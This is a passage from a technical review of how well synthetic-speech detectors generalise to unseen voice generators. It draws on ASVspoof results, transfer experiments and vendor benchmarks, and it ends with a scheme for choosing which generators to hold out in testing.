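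The vocoder results give some support to the idea that related designs share artifacts. A detector trained on MelGAN had EERs between 1.0% and 2.0% on three other vocoders of the MelGAN family, and 1.6% on Parallel WaveGAN. On BigVGAN it did no better than guessing, with an EER of 48.6%. But Wang and colleagues took MelGAN, its three relatives and Parallel WaveGAN from one public code repository, so the transfer could be due to a shared training recipe or a shared design. Here too, transfer depended on which generator the detector was trained on. Training on UnivNet, another vocoder, gave an EER of 1.2% on MelGAN, but training on MelGAN gave 34.5% on UnivNet.

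Shared components also help explain some of the transfer from vocoders to complete speech generators. XTTS, YourTTS and VITS all produce their waveforms with decoders based on HiFi-GAN, and a detector trained on recordings rebuilt by HiFi-GAN had EERs of 0.1%, 0.0% and 2.9% on them. But it did just as well on Bark and Zonos, which use neural codecs, and it failed on F5-TTS with an EER of 58.7%. Knowing which vocoder a vendor uses is therefore not enough to predict whether a detector will transfer.

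Detectors trained on text-to-speech performed at or near chance on rebuilt recordings, with average EERs between 44% and 50%. A rebuilt recording keeps the real speaker's timing, accent and background noise, and only the vocoder's traces distinguish it from the original. Complete text-to-speech output differs from a volunteer's recording in many more ways, so a detector can separate the two without learning anything about vocoders.

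Some of those differences may have little to do with generation. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Common Voice recordings in the test with speech from the US Congress, and the fakes with synthetic versions of that speech, the Spark-TTS detector's EER on its own training generator rose from 0.1% to 32.0%. On two of the OpenVoice voices it reached 99.8%. An EER that high means that the detector consistently rated the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings, rather than scoring them at random. This would be expected if it had learned to associate Common Voice's recording quality with genuine speech.

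### Evidence that one generator can be enough

Other experiments found much better transfer. The best-known early example is CNNSpot, a 2020 image classifier trained on images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). According to *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), CNNSpot also worked on images from generators absent from its training data, which suggested that synthetic images share detectable low-level statistics.

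Ustinov, Yordanov and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for commercial speech generators in *Cross-Technology Generalization in Synthesized Speech Detection*. They used the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a network pretrained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. The network divides a spectrogram into small overlapping squares and learns how they relate to one another. They fine-tuned it on 102 clips from ElevenLabs and 500 genuine clips from Common Voice, then tested it on two generators not used in training.

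| Test generator | Synthetic clips | EER |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs (used in training) | 927 | 0.53% |
| NotebookLM | 257 | 3.22% |
| MiniMax | 59 | 3.41% |

The average on the two new generators was 3.3%, and Ustinov and colleagues conclude that neural voice generators probably share some artifacts. If that held widely, a detector built on one vendor's generator could work well on others after very little training.

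Image researchers, including Pandey, have trained detectors on autoencoder copies of real photographs instead of generated images. Each copy has the same content, size and format as its original, which removes many shortcuts, but Pandey's detector still did much worse on some generators than on others.

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of copying process matters. They trained two detectors of the same design on copies of the same photographs. One detector's copies were made by the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder, and the other's by SRGAN, a GAN that restores detail to degraded images. The autoencoder-trained detector did better on images from diffusion models, and the SRGAN-trained detector did better on images from GANs. Training on copies removes differences in content, but the detector still learns the artifacts of whichever process made the copies.

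Training on a simple mix of both kinds of copy did not combine their strengths, and on several test sets it gave a weaker compromise. Li and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the two training goals. They compared the changes that training on each kind of copy would make to the detector's weights, using the cosine between them, which is 1 when the changes agree and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine averaged 0.015 over 50 batches and was negative in 14 of them. This is evidence that the two kinds of copy rarely help each other, but an average so close to zero is weak evidence of conflict. Li and colleagues instead trained a separate expert for each kind of copy, froze both, and trained a small network to combine them.

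A single generator can also produce more variety than researchers usually get from it. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, adjusted a generator to make images that a detector was more likely to accept as real. They did this by reducing −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability that an image is synthetic. This is the same loss that a detector's training applies to genuine files. A second term penalised images that looked too different from the generator's normal output, so that the results stayed realistic. They then fine-tuned the detector on the new images.

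One round of this raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and synthetic images, by 14.6% across seven test collections for a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two further rounds added only 1.3% and 0.7%. A stronger pretrained detector, trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies, gained 6.5% from one round. Some of the apparent overfitting to a generator is therefore overfitting to its default settings, and a vendor could reduce it without access to a competitor's product.

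### Why the results disagree

The ElevenLabs experiment used small samples, but that cannot explain its low error rates. An EER of 3.41% on 59 MiniMax clips corresponds to two missed fakes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 12%. For NotebookLM, with about eight misses in 257 clips, the interval is roughly 1% to 6%. The true uncertainty may be larger, because NotebookLM's podcasts reuse a few voices and clips of the same voice are not independent. Even so, an error rate of 12% would be far better than the worst results in AUDETER.

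The choice of test generators explains more. In AUDETER, the detector trained on Spark-TTS was tested on 14 other sets of text-to-speech clips, counting each OpenVoice voice separately. Its EER was below 3.3% on ten of them, so a random pick of two sets would have a 49% chance of including only sets below that level. The detector trained on XTTS had an EER below 3.3% on only three of the 14, which reduces the chance to about 3%. A detector can therefore transfer well to two generators and still fail badly on others. ElevenLabs may also simply be a good generator to train on.

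Both experiments used Common Voice for the genuine speech in training and testing, so AUDETER's results with congressional speech are a warning about the ElevenLabs study too. All three generators in that study produce clean, professional-sounding voices, while volunteers record Common Voice on their own equipment. A detector could exploit that difference and appear to transfer between vendors. Ustinov and colleagues also distorted the synthetic training clips in eleven ways, including MP3 compression, but distorted the genuine clips in only two. They did this so that the detector would focus on artifacts that survive processing, but it could also learn differences created by the unequal treatment. A test with genuine speech from another source would show how much of the 3.3% depends on these choices.

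Pretraining accounts for some of the difference. In the SpeechFake table, the average EER on unfamiliar types of generator, excluding commercial services, falls from 26.9% for plain AASIST to 12.5% for the version with XLS-R. On familiar types, both average about 4%, so an evaluator who looked only at those results would have missed the benefit of pretraining on new generators. But the AUDETER detectors, which also used XLS-R, and Effort, which uses a pretrained vision model, still failed on some generators.

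The early success with images depended partly on how closely the generators were related. Hu and colleagues note that GANs dominated the first collections of synthetic images, so a detector trained on one GAN was often tested on others. When they applied an existing version of CNNSpot to their scientific figures without retraining, it detected 2.74% of the synthetic figures and classified 99.60% of the real ones as real. This was a harder test than a change of generator alone, because a diagram full of text looks nothing like CNNSpot's training images. But retraining on figures did not restore the earlier level of transfer between generators. CNNSpot trained on Nano Banana detected 78.46% of Nano Banana figures and 40.04% of GPT figures.

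The two bodies of evidence are compatible if generators share some artifacts and only some detectors trained on one generator rely on them. An average over a few test generators can't show whether a particular detector does. The results for individual generators, especially the worst one, are more informative.

### What more generators add

Training on several generators is the usual remedy, but collections with more generators also tend to have more clips, more speakers and more kinds of recording. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) varied the number of generators and the amount of data separately. They took 16 open-source generators from SpeechFake, including text-to-speech systems, voice cloners and vocoders, with 40,000 synthetic clips from each. All the clips derived from the same two collections of genuine speech. They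 trained detectors on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 generators, using between 6.25% and 100% of each generator's clips, and always included one genuine clip for every four synthetic ones.

The detector was an XLS-R model with 300 million parameters. For each combination of generator count and clip volume, the researchers trained it three times with different randomly chosen generators, so that the result would not depend on one lucky choice. They then averaged its performance over ten outside test sets.

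The best overall result came from using 2,500 clips from each of 16 generators. This was much better than using the full 40,000 clips from one generator, although the total number of synthetic clips was the same. Adding more clips from each generator helped when there were few generators, but the benefit soon levelled off. A million more clips from a vendor's existing product would therefore help researchers less than it may seem.

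To summarise performance in one number, Huang, Mao and Qian combined the EER with the error rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5, using the harmonic mean:

combined error = 2 × EER × fixed-threshold error ÷ (EER + fixed-threshold error).

If the EER is 10% and the fixed-threshold error is 30%, the combined error is 15%, while the ordinary average is 20%. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number, so a detector that ranks files well but has a badly placed threshold scores better than it would with an ordinary average.

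At full data volume, the combined error roughly followed a power law, *N*^(−b), where *N* is the number of generators and *b* is a positive constant estimated from the results. Each doubling of *N* therefore reduces the error by the same proportion. If that reduction were 10%, the first would take one additional generator, the second two more, and the third four more. Sixteen generators would leave 66% of the original error. The law fits well between 1 and 16 generators, but five points in that range are not much evidence about what would happen with 100.

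Adding generators greatly improved accuracy at the fixed threshold but affected the EER, the other component of the combined error, less consistently. In a parallel experiment with up to eight collections of genuine speech, adding collections lowered the EER but sometimes reduced accuracy at the fixed threshold. The researchers suggest that varied fakes help the detector label fakes with confidence, while varied genuine speech helps it model real recordings better. A company that buys access to more vendors' generators but keeps the same genuine recordings may therefore get only part of the benefit.

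AUDETER reports a similar result. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on all 21 of their generators and two collections of genuine speech, and got an EER of 4.17% on In-the-Wild, an outside collection of recordings of public figures. Cutting the generators to ten while keeping both collections raised the EER to 5.18%. Keeping all 21 generators but removing one collection of genuine speech raised it much more, to 12.13%. These are the best results from each setting rather than averages, so the exact differences deserve some caution.

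Adding generators can also make a detector worse. When Wang and colleagues trained another detector design on all 21 generators, its EER on DFADD, a separate collection, was 27.68%, compared with 11.93% for the publicly released version of the same design. They suspected that a few generators with very distinctive artifacts had dominated training. They identified Spark-TTS and BigVGAN as the worst of these, trained first on the other 19, then added these two while penalising changes to what the detector had already learned. The EER on DFADD fell to 6.27%.

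That experiment changed the training method as well as the order of the generators, so it doesn't prove that Spark-TTS was harmful. In the single-generator table, Spark-TTS was one of the best generators to train on. A generator's value seems to depend on what else is in the training set, so it is safest to test each addition on generators that stay out of training.

Balancing the data is a simpler precaution. When Huang, Mao and Qian combined 12 public datasets totaling about 6,400 hours of audio, their detector's average EER was 3.29%. Taking at most 500 clips from each pairing of a generator with a source of genuine speech left about 200 hours but lowered the EER to 2.77%. A cap of 2,500 clips gave 2.69%. The large datasets had outweighed the small ones in training, as one vendor's samples could if it supplied many more than the others.

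### A test on nine commercial services

Huang, Mao and Qian trained detectors on a balanced pool of about 12,000 hours and tested them on nine commercial speech services, with 2,500 English and 2,500 Chinese clips from each. They compared these detectors with a two-billion-parameter one that other researchers released in 2025 and had trained on 74,000 hours of speech without such balancing. The table shows the percentage of synthetic clips that each detector caught at a threshold of 0.5.

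| Service | Baseline, 2 billion parameters | Balanced training, 300 million | Balanced training, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.54% | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| Microsoft | 85.42% | 99.84% | 99.92% |
| OpenAI | 99.20% | 98.04% | 98.92% |
| ElevenLabs | 81.90% | 92.12% | 86.30% |
| Alibaba's Aliyun | 96.06% | 98.92% | 99.78% |
| Baidu | 98.96% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| iFlytek | 99.34% | 99.98% | 99.96% |
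| MiniMax | 76.48% | 90.50% | 91.94% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 39.88% | 55.94% | 87.32% |
| Average | 86.31% | 92.81% | 96.01% |

The baseline caught 86.31% of clips on average, but its rate ranged from 99.54% on Google to 39.88% on Qwen3. Qwen3 is one of two Alibaba services in the test, and the baseline caught 96.06% of the clips from the other. A detector that works well on a vendor's older product may therefore work poorly on its newer one.

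The one-billion-parameter detector raised the catch rate on Qwen3 to 87.32%, even though it is less than half the baseline's size. More varied training data probably explains some of the improvement, but model size also matters, since the 300-million-parameter version was trained on the same data and caught only 55.94%. On ElevenLabs, however, the smaller model did better.

The training data also resembled some of the nine services more than others. The training pool drew on SpeechFake, whose tools include EdgeTTS, which uses Microsoft voices, and this may explain the near-perfect result on Microsoft. The pool also contained speech from CosyVoice, an open-source generator from Alibaba. If CosyVoice and Qwen3 share components, part of the improvement on Qwen3 came from training on a related generator.

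The test contained no genuine speech, so it measured missed fakes but not false alarms. A detector that called every file synthetic would score 100% in every row. On eight public test sets that did include genuine speech, the one-billion-parameter model had an average EER of 1.65%, compared with 3.94% for the baseline, so its higher catch rates are unlikely to come only from a greater tendency to label speech fake. But these results don't show how often the model would flag real callers at the threshold that caught 87.32% of Qwen3's clips.

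Detection rates also differ by language within a single service. The one-billion-parameter model caught 98.24% of Qwen3's Chinese clips and 76.40% of its English ones. The baseline caught 99.84% of ElevenLabs' Chinese clips but only 63.97% of its English ones. A buyer who tested the baseline only in Chinese would have expected it to catch nearly all ElevenLabs fakes, but it missed more than a third of the English ones.

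## What anti-spoofing challenges show about unseen generators

Researchers who measure transfer themselves usually choose both the training and the test generators. Public challenges split the work between organisers and participating teams. In ASVspoof, which speech researchers have run since 2015, the organisers release labelled files for training, then unlabelled files from generators they chose, and each team returns a score for every file. The series began as a way to protect automatic speaker verification, which confirms a person's identity from their voice. It has since become a standard source of training and test data for synthetic speech detection.

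In ASVspoof papers, an "attack" is any method of making fake speech. It may be a text-to-speech system, a voice converter, or either of these with an extra filter, so a list of 16 attacks can contain far fewer than 16 generators.

### From known attacks to unseen ones

The first challenge tested detectors on ten attacks, five that also appeared in the development data and five that were new, according to *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a survey of the field. The genuine recordings had little noise in either case, so the organisers could compare a detector's errors on familiar and new attacks with little else changing.

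Later editions relied more heavily on unfamiliar attacks. (The 2017 edition dealt only with replayed recordings, which need no generator.)

| Edition | Attacks for training and development | Attacks for evaluation | Processing of the evaluation files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | The same 5, plus 5 new ones | None to speak of |
| 2019, synthetic speech task | 6 | 13, most of them new | None to speak of |
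| 2021, deepfake track | None of its own; teams used the 2019 data | A more varied set, including fakes from contests for voice converters | Media compression, such as MP3 |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | 8 for training, 8 others for development | 16 others | Telephone, media and neural codecs |

The counts for 2019 come from *SASV 2022* (2022), which reused the 2019 data for a related challenge. *Spooftral* (2026) reports that teams in the 2021 challenge trained on clean speech from 2019 and were tested on compressed files. Poor results in 2021 could therefore come from the new attacks, the compression, or both.

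ASVspoof 5 fully separates the training attacks from the evaluation attacks, so a detector can no longer score well by recognising attacks it trained on. But the evaluation set also doesn't show how well the detector does on those attacks, which the diagonal of a transfer table would show. Without that result, it is harder to attribute a high error rate to new generators.

### How ASVspoof 5 worked

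The organisers of the fifth edition describe it in three papers that share the main title *ASVspoof 5*. The paper by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) gives the basic design and the first results.

| Part of the data | Speakers | Genuine files | Synthetic files | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

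No speaker or attack appears in more than one part. The genuine speech comes from audiobooks that volunteers recorded at home or at work with their own equipment. Earlier editions mainly used about 100 speakers recorded in one nearly echo-free room, which made both the real and the synthetic speech cleaner than most recordings a detector will have to classify.

Two groups of outside contributors made the fakes. The first group built the eight training attacks, all text-to-speech, and the organisers trained surrogate detectors on them. The second group built the development and evaluation attacks, and could test its fakes against the surrogate detectors and adjust its generators. Many of the test fakes therefore came from people trying to evade detectors trained on the first group's attacks. Commercial vendors don't normally try to evade detectors, so the challenge may be harder in this respect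 than simply testing a detector on another vendor's generator. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also use adversarial filters designed to fool a detector, a speaker verification system or both.

The organisers passed many of the evaluation files, both genuine and synthetic, through one of 11 kinds of codec or telephone processing, but not the training or development files. The evaluation files therefore differed from the training files in attacks, speakers and processing at the same time.

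Teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they could train only on the training part and use the development part for validation. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and pretrained models, provided these did not include any speakers or utterances from the evaluation part.

| System | Condition | EER |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, organisers' baseline | Closed | 36.04% |
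| AASIST, organisers' baseline | Closed | 29.12% |
| Best entry | Closed | 8.61% |
| Best entry | Open | 2.59% |

Both baselines had done well on earlier ASVspoof data. The best closed-condition entry shows that a detector trained on eight attacks can do much better than AASIST, but error rates rose quickly down the ranking, and the fifth-placed team had an EER of 14.75%. Across the top five entries in each condition, most combined between two and ten detectors.

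### What outside data and pretrained models changed

The gap between the winning EERs, 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one, understates the benefit of the open rules because different teams won. Nine named teams entered both conditions and used a pretrained speech model in the open one, which allows a better comparison. Their average EER was 22.1% in the closed condition and 5.7% in the open one. T27, for example, went from 26.17% to 3.42%.

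Another team, T47, serves as a rough control. It entered both conditions without a pretrained model and had an EER of 9.18% in each, which ranked second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

These comparisons don't show whether the pretrained models or the outside data contributed more, because the open rules also let teams add fakes from other generators. The winning team did so, using vocoders and text-to-speech systems. A later experiment by Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), reported in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, comes closer to an answer. They took W2V-BERT 2.0, a model with about 600 million parameters pretrained on 4.5 million hours of speech, and left its weights unchanged. They trained only about 7 million extra parameters on the data that ASVspoof 5 provides, and the resulting detector had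 an EER of 3.60%.

That is good evidence that knowledge of real speech accounts for much of the improvement, even when the fakes come from only a few generators. But the result isn't directly comparable with the 2.59%, because Farhadipour and colleagues used the version of the test meant for speaker verification, which leaves out MP3, M4A and the neural codec EnCodec. The 4.5 million hours of speech may also include some of the audiobook readers.

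The same detector had an EER of 0.24% on the development data. Its training data included neither the development nor the evaluation attacks, yet its EER was 15 times higher on the evaluation data. Codecs and adversarial filters probably explain part of the difference. Even so, a vendor that reported only the results on the eight development attacks would have given a very misleading impression of how well the detector handled the 16 evaluation attacks.

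### Which attacks were hardest

In January 2026, the organisers published their second paper reporting results, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), which breaks the entries down by attack. Its error score is the missed-fake rate plus 1.9 times the false alarm rate, at the threshold that minimises the total. A perfect detector would score 0, and one that accepted every file would score 1.

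In the closed condition, MaryTTS (attack A19) was the hardest of the highlighted attacks to detect. It is one of the oldest, and it joins short pieces of recorded speech instead of generating a waveform with a neural network. XTTS, a modern voice cloner, was among the easiest. All eight training attacks were neural systems, so these results are consistent with detectors having learned the traces of neural generation. A buyer who tests a detector only against the latest products could therefore miss a weakness to an old one.

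When detectors could use open data and pretrained models, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect. A28, a publicly released version of the voice cloner YourTTS, became the hardest, with a typical detection cost of 0.33 among the better half of the entries.

No entry was best on every attack. The order of the top three closed entries sometimes reversed from one attack to another, which Wang and colleagues (2026) read as "a degree of attack-dependent overfitting". The results support this reading, since some detectors were nearly perfect on one attack and very poor on another. Differences in how hard the attacks are for any detector could explain part of the variation, but not the reversals in order.

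### How unseen the unseen attacks were

The organisers used different attacks in each part of the data, but different attacks can still be closely related. Readers can use the list in Wang and colleagues (2024) to group the attacks by underlying generator.

| Underlying generator | Development attacks | Evaluation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ToucanTTS | A09, A10 | A21, A22, A23, A31 |
| In-house system that joins recorded speech | A12 | A20 |
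| In-house voice converter | A16 | A26, A27 |
| YourTTS | A14 | A28 |
| ZMM-TTS | None | A17, A18, A30 |
| DiffVC | None | A25, A32 |
| MaryTTS | None | A19 |
| XTTS | None | A29 |
| In-house voice converter, listed separately | None | A24 |

Half of the 16 evaluation attacks build on a generator that also appears in the development data. Some are variants of that generator, as A22 is of A09. Others are the same generator with something added. A23 is A09 plus an adversarial filter, and A26 is A16 with the original recording's background noise put back. Only five of the nine underlying generators are new, and possibly fewer, because A24 has the same brief description as A16.

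The eight training attacks also cover only four designs. Three are versions of GlowTTS, three are versions of GradTTS, and the other two are FastPitch and VITS.

None of those four designs returns by name in the evaluation, so the evaluation data is fairly well separated from the training data. It is less well separated from the development data, which the closed rules let teams use to decide which detector to submit. Attacks related to half of those in the test set could therefore influence that decision. A generator is fully held out only if it plays no part in training, model selection or threshold setting.

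It is unclear how much having a related attack in the development data helped. The development data included a contributor's version of YourTTS as attack A14, but the released version was still the hardest attack in the open condition. XTTS had no related attack in the development data and was among the easiest in the closed condition. Shared components do not explain this pattern either, because VITS was among the training attacks and its decoder is related to those of both YourTTS and XTTS.

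For a stricter result, an evaluator could recompute a detector's error on the five new generators alone. That error might be higher or lower than the published average, but it would match the claim that the generators were new.

The list also matches the commercial market poorly, because it includes research systems, open-source tools and in-house systems but no closed commercial service. According to *ASVspoof 5*, the database paper by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025), the contributors trained most of their generators on other parts of the audiobook collection that supplied the genuine speech. This was sensible, because matching sources leave a detector fewer shortcuts. But different companies train on different recordings and may process the finished audio in their own ways, and ASVspoof 5 doesn't measure how well a detector handles those differences.

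### Taking the winners to other test sets

The organisers invited the top five open teams to run their detectors on older data, and four agreed. The test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 synthetic files from each of several collections, including In-the-Wild, whose recordings of public figures come from the internet. The table gives the range and average of the four EERs that Wang and colleagues (2026) report for each collection.

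| Test data | Lowest EER | Highest EER | Average EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% | 19.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.6% | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The average EER across the four detectors was 3.8% on ASVspoof 5 and 14.5% on the other sets. Generators from 2015 and 2019 were no easier to detect than the recent ones, although their speech was generally less convincing. One likely reason is that the genuine files also differed. The older collections contain studio recordings, which would be difficult for a detector that had learned to associate the quirks of home recording with genuine speech. The table is strong evidence that success in one challenge does not carry over to other data, but it doesn't show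 how much of the increase in error is due to the generators.

The organisers also trained one design, a wav2vec 2.0 model with a small classifier, on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. Two are useful here because they contain newer kinds of generated speech. Codecfake has speech made with neural codecs, and SONAR has output from several recent speech generators. The table gives EERs.

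| Trained on | In-the-Wild | Codecfake | SONAR | All 14 sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2015 | 12.30% | 36.53% | 19.17% | 25.95% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 10.68% | 34.10% | 33.03% | 21.84% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 2.50% | 21.68% | 25.59% | 15.20% |
| ASVspoof 2015 and 5 | 2.01% | 25.88% | 15.48% | 12.65% |
| All three | 3.06% | 25.09% | 25.64% | 14.09% |

Training on ASVspoof 5 gave much better results overall than training on the 2019 data. But the same detector had an EER of 2.50% on In-the-Wild and 25.59% on SONAR. A vendor could publish only the first figure and truthfully say it came from a test on real deepfakes from the internet.

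The 2015 data was the best single training set for SONAR, even though it has the oldest fakes. Training on the 2019 data gave an EER of 33.03%, meaning about a third of the files were misclassified at the balanced threshold. Adding the 2019 data to the combination of 2015 and ASVspoof 5 raised the EER from 15.48% to 25.64%. Newer or larger training sets are usually better, but the table shows that this doesn't hold for every group of generators. The table covers only one design and one set of results, so it doesn't establish that the 2019 data is harmful in general.

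### VoxENES 2026

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten generators, most of them released in 2025. Several of the generators come from companies, including Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice 3, ByteDance's Seed-VC and Resemble AI's Chatterbox. The collection has 3,028 genuine clips, 4,600 synthetic clips, and ten copies of each synthetic clip altered by, for example, compression, noise or a change of speed. The four detectors below have clear links to ASVspoof.

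| Detector | Trained on | EER, unprocessed fakes | EER, all fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 26.7% | 28.98% |
| Wav2Vec2-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 52.6% | 51.53% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 41.0% | 39.16% |
| AASIST2 | ASVspoof 2019 | 54.4% | 57.86% |

The best of the eight detectors had an overall EER of 28.98%, which is far too high for practical use. The four detectors not in the table had EERs from 43% to 56%. Seed-VC was the hardest generator, and no detector had an EER below 41% on it.

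The two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 differ by 26 points on unprocessed fakes, so we can infer little about what a detector learned just by knowing its training set. Sharma and Wang's tables do not include the detectors' scores on the data used to train them. Without those scores, a near-chance result on VoxENES could mean that a detector failed to transfer or that its public version never worked well.

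The overall figure may also mislead because Sharma and Wang processed only the fakes. Adding loud white noise to them cut the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 17.4%, and that of another model, RawNet2, from 51.3% to 27.9%. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently. A simpler explanation is that the detectors could identify the fakes by the added noise, since none of the genuine files had it. The poor results on unprocessed fakes are therefore a safer guide to performance on new generators. MP3 compression had the opposite effect on the best detector, raising its EER to 48.4%, which suggests that the detector relied heavily on fine detail that compression removes.

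### A near-perfect score from a detection company

A November 2026 report seems to conflict with these results. Neural Defend, a company that sells detectors, tested its own ARCAS 290M model on the complete ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an EER of 0.14%, less than an eighteenth of the best challenge entry's. The model misclassified 521 of 680,774 files. Of the 302 fakes it missed, 146 came from the released version of YourTTS, which challenge entrants had also struggled to detect.

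The comparison between Neural Defend and the challenge entries is uneven because the company does not name its training data. It says it did no fine-tuning for any particular benchmark, but its general training data may have included the public ASVspoof 5 training files or speech from the generators used in the challenge. XTTS and YourTTS are free to download, and the organisers have since released the whole database, including the evaluation part. This does not show that Neural Defend trained on the test files, but the 0.14% figure cannot be taken as a measure of how its model handles generators absent from its training data.

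Other detection companies also do very well on this test. Selvarajan and colleagues list EERs from a public leaderboard, Speech DF Arena, of 0.38% for Modulate, 0.45% for Resemble AI and 0.79% for Hiya. Resemble sells a voice generator as well as a detector, and none of its generators appear by name on the attack list. Its low EER shows that a generator vendor can supply a detector that works on other people's systems. The leaderboard figure comes with no account of the training data, so it doesn't show whether a vendor could produce such a detector by training on its own output.

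Neural Defend's other results help to show how far its score carries.

| Test collection | What it contains | EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | Audiobook speech and 16 attacks | 0.14% |
| SpeechFake, open-source part | 31 generators in 13 languages | 0.23% |
| ShiftySpeech | Mostly real recordings rebuilt by vocoders | 0.94% |
| CodecFake+, generated speech | 17 generators that use neural codecs | 1.62% |
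| EchoFake, before replay | 11 recent voice cloners | 0.15% |
| EchoFake, after replay | The same kinds of fakes, played aloud and re-recorded | 16.29% |
| ML-ITW | Social media clips in 14 languages | 11.05% |

The results are excellent across dozens of systems when files are synthetic throughout and come straight from the generator. LlamaPartialSpoof contains 33,461 fully synthetic clips made with six systems, including ElevenLabs, and the model missed only 11 of them. Neural Defend also reports 99.93% accuracy on a leaderboard run by the company Podonos. The leaderboard uses recent voice cloning and keeps its labels private, so leaked answers would not explain the score, but prior training on the same generators might.

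ML-ITW is probably closest to what a journalist would submit. Its generators are unknown and largely commercial, and Neural Defend did not train on it. The model detected 78.84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.26% of the genuine clips. It gave most of the fakes it missed very low scores, so changing the threshold would catch few of them. It still did much better than the research detectors in the comparison. The best of those, trained on SpoofCeleb, had an EER of 27.65%, while the same design trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 49.40%, which is about chance. A detector trained on the 2019 data also did poorly on SpeechFake, with an EER of 23.78%, compared with 3.54% for one trained on SpeechFake itself.

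New generators cannot fully explain the weaker results on social media. In EchoFake, playing the fakes through a loudspeaker cut the share of them the model caught from 99.84% to 57.62%, although the generators were the same. ML-ITW clips have been through platform compression and often contain music or noise. The 11.05% is therefore a realistic estimate for that kind of material, but it does not isolate the effect of moving to commercial voices.

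PartialEdit contains real sentences in which a speech editor has replaced one word. ARCAS 290M caught about a third of the edited files, but it caught all of them when the whole file had also passed through the editor's neural codec. Selvarajan and colleagues conclude that the model responds to codec traces across the file and not to the edit. PartialEdit has no genuine sentences that went through the same codec, so it can't be used to measure how often the model would mislabel them as fake.

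### From unseen attacks to unseen vendors

The challenges give direct evidence that detectors trained on a limited set of generators overfit to those generators. Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that current detectors "overfit to the acoustic or generative traits of specific datasets", and the results on older collections support this. The best open entries also show that detectors with broad pretraining can achieve a low average error on new attacks. Neither finding is specifically about vendors, since no team in ASVspoof 5 trained a detector on one company's product and was then tested on another's.

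Applying this result to vendors relies on an analogy, but a fairly good one. The eight attacks in the training set used only four designs. A company's catalogue could easily be less varied, with several voices or versions sharing one decoder. If four designs were too few for the AASIST baseline to learn what synthetic speech has in common, we should not expect training on one product line to work better.

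The analogy is imperfect because detectors may transfer better between vendors than between the challenge's attacks, at least for some pairs. Contributors to the challenge tuned many of the test fakes against surrogate detectors, so a rival vendor's speech may be easier to catch. A commercial service may also offer more voices, languages and styles than a contributor did, and two vendors may share a published vocoder.

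The evaluation comes closest to comparing vendors with two released voice cloners, YourTTS (A28) and XTTS (A29), both from Coqui, a speech technology company that published its models. YourTTS was the hardest attack in the open condition. Selvarajan and colleagues report that even Neural Defend's model had an EER about five times higher on YourTTS (0.32%) than on XTTS (0.06%). Anyone claiming that a detector works on Coqui's speech would therefore need to say which model they tested.

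The public data would support a more direct experiment. A researcher could train one detector on the three GlowTTS attacks and another on the three GradTTS attacks, with the same genuine speech and the same number of files. A third detector would train on an equal number of files from all eight attacks. Testing all three on new files from the training attacks would supply the missing results for generators the detectors had trained on. The unprocessed evaluation files would then show how much worse the two narrowly trained detectors perform than the third on each new generator. The versions within each family would stand in for one vendor's successive releases, though only repeating the experiment with commercial services would settle the question for real products.

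## Choosing which generators to hold out

A held-out generator may be nearly identical to one the detector trained on or share nothing with it, and a good result supports a different claim in each case. The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What is new about the test generator | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Only the voice or prompt | The detector recognises this generator's output on other content |
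| The version | The detector still works after this update |
| The rest of the system, with the same vocoder or decoder | The detector recognises that component in another product |
| The architecture | The detector has learned something that is not tied to one design |
| The vendor, with no known shared components | The detector works beyond one company's products |
| The release date, which falls after the developer froze the detector | The detector worked on generators that nobody could have trained it on |

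The order is approximate because design, vendor and release date can vary independently. For example, a rival's product may contain the same decoder as the training generator, and a new release may be only a minor revision of the previous one. The most demanding test uses a generator with a new design, from another vendor, released after the freeze.

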